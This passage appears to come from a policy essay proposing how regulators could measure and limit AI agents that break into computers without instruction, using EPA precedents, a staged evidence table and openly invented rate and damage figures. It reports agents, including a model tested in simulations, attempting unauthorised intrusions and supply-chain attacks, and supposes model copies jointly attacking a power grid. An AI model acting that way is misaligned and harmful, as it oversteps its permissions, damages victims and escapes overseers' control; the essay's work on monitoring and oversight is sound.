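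Legislators can also make delay hurt the people who benefit from it. In 1984 Congress, impatient with the EPA, banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste. The ban would take effect in stages, and in May 1990 it would extend to any waste that still had no EPA treatment standard. Industry now had a strong reason to want the standards, and the agency finished the last of them that month.

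### From a first report to a binding limit

AI agents that break into other people's computers without being told to are a good hazard to measure first, because the early stages of the work already exist.

| Stage | Evidence needed | What the government could then require |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | A few well-documented cases, with the agents' instructions and permissions | Reports of every attempt, successful or not |
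| Reproduction | Two laboratories see the behaviour in the same simulation | A standard test before release, with published results |
| Rate | Attempts per million agent-hours in a random sample of real use | The safeguards of the best developers |
| Damage | The share of attempts that succeed, and the loss from each | Stricter safeguards where they are worth their cost |
| Limit | A public decision on an acceptable rate | A binding limit and staged release |

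The reports came from the incidents of 2026. The second stage has also begun, since the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempts unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A second laboratory would now have to reproduce the result with the same settings.

Nobody has published the rate of attempted break-ins in real use, so the figures that follow are invented. Suppose agents work 100 million hours a month, and independent reviewers examine a random 100,000 of those hours and find five attempted break-ins. That gives an estimate of 50 attempts per million hours, with a 95 percent range of about 16 to 117, or about 5,000 attempts a month. The reviewers should also check that the models with the worst results in the simulation have the highest rates in use. If they do not, the standard test needs replacing. If the best developers'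 agents make only ten attempts per million hours, the government can require every developer to match that rate without first estimating the damage, as the EPA did with toxic air pollutants.

To estimate the damage, investigators follow up the attempts. If 2 percent succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000 on average, the agents cause 100 break-ins and $20 million of damage a month, or $240 million a year. A safeguard that prevents half of this damage for $100 million a year is then worth having.

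The legislature can now choose a limit and know roughly what it would achieve. A limit of one attempt per million agent-hours would mean about two successful break-ins a month and $5 million of damage a year. By the 3/n rule, a model must run for three million hours without an attempt to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit. At full use that takes less than a day, so a regulator could keep a new model in a limited release, with few permissions, until it had run those hours. If the monitoring software catches only half of all attempts, the model needs six million hours. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for continuing evaluation grounded in law rather than one-off tests. It would be necessary here because a software update or a new type of customer could change the rate. The legislature would have to revisit the limit as use grew, since ten times as many agent-hours at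 the same rate would bring ten times as many break-ins.

These figures describe ordinary break-ins. They would be of little use for estimating the risk of thousands of copies of a model attacking a power grid together, because the average loss from past cases does not include such an event and the copies would not fail independently. The regulator would still need barriers against that danger like those reactor designers used, such as tight limits on what agents can reach and, as California's experts recommend, proof that the developer can shut its models down in an emergency. The legislature could also set a deadline like the one for hazardous waste. If developers and evaluators had not agreed on a standard test within two years, agents would lose unsupervised access to critical systems until a test was agreed.
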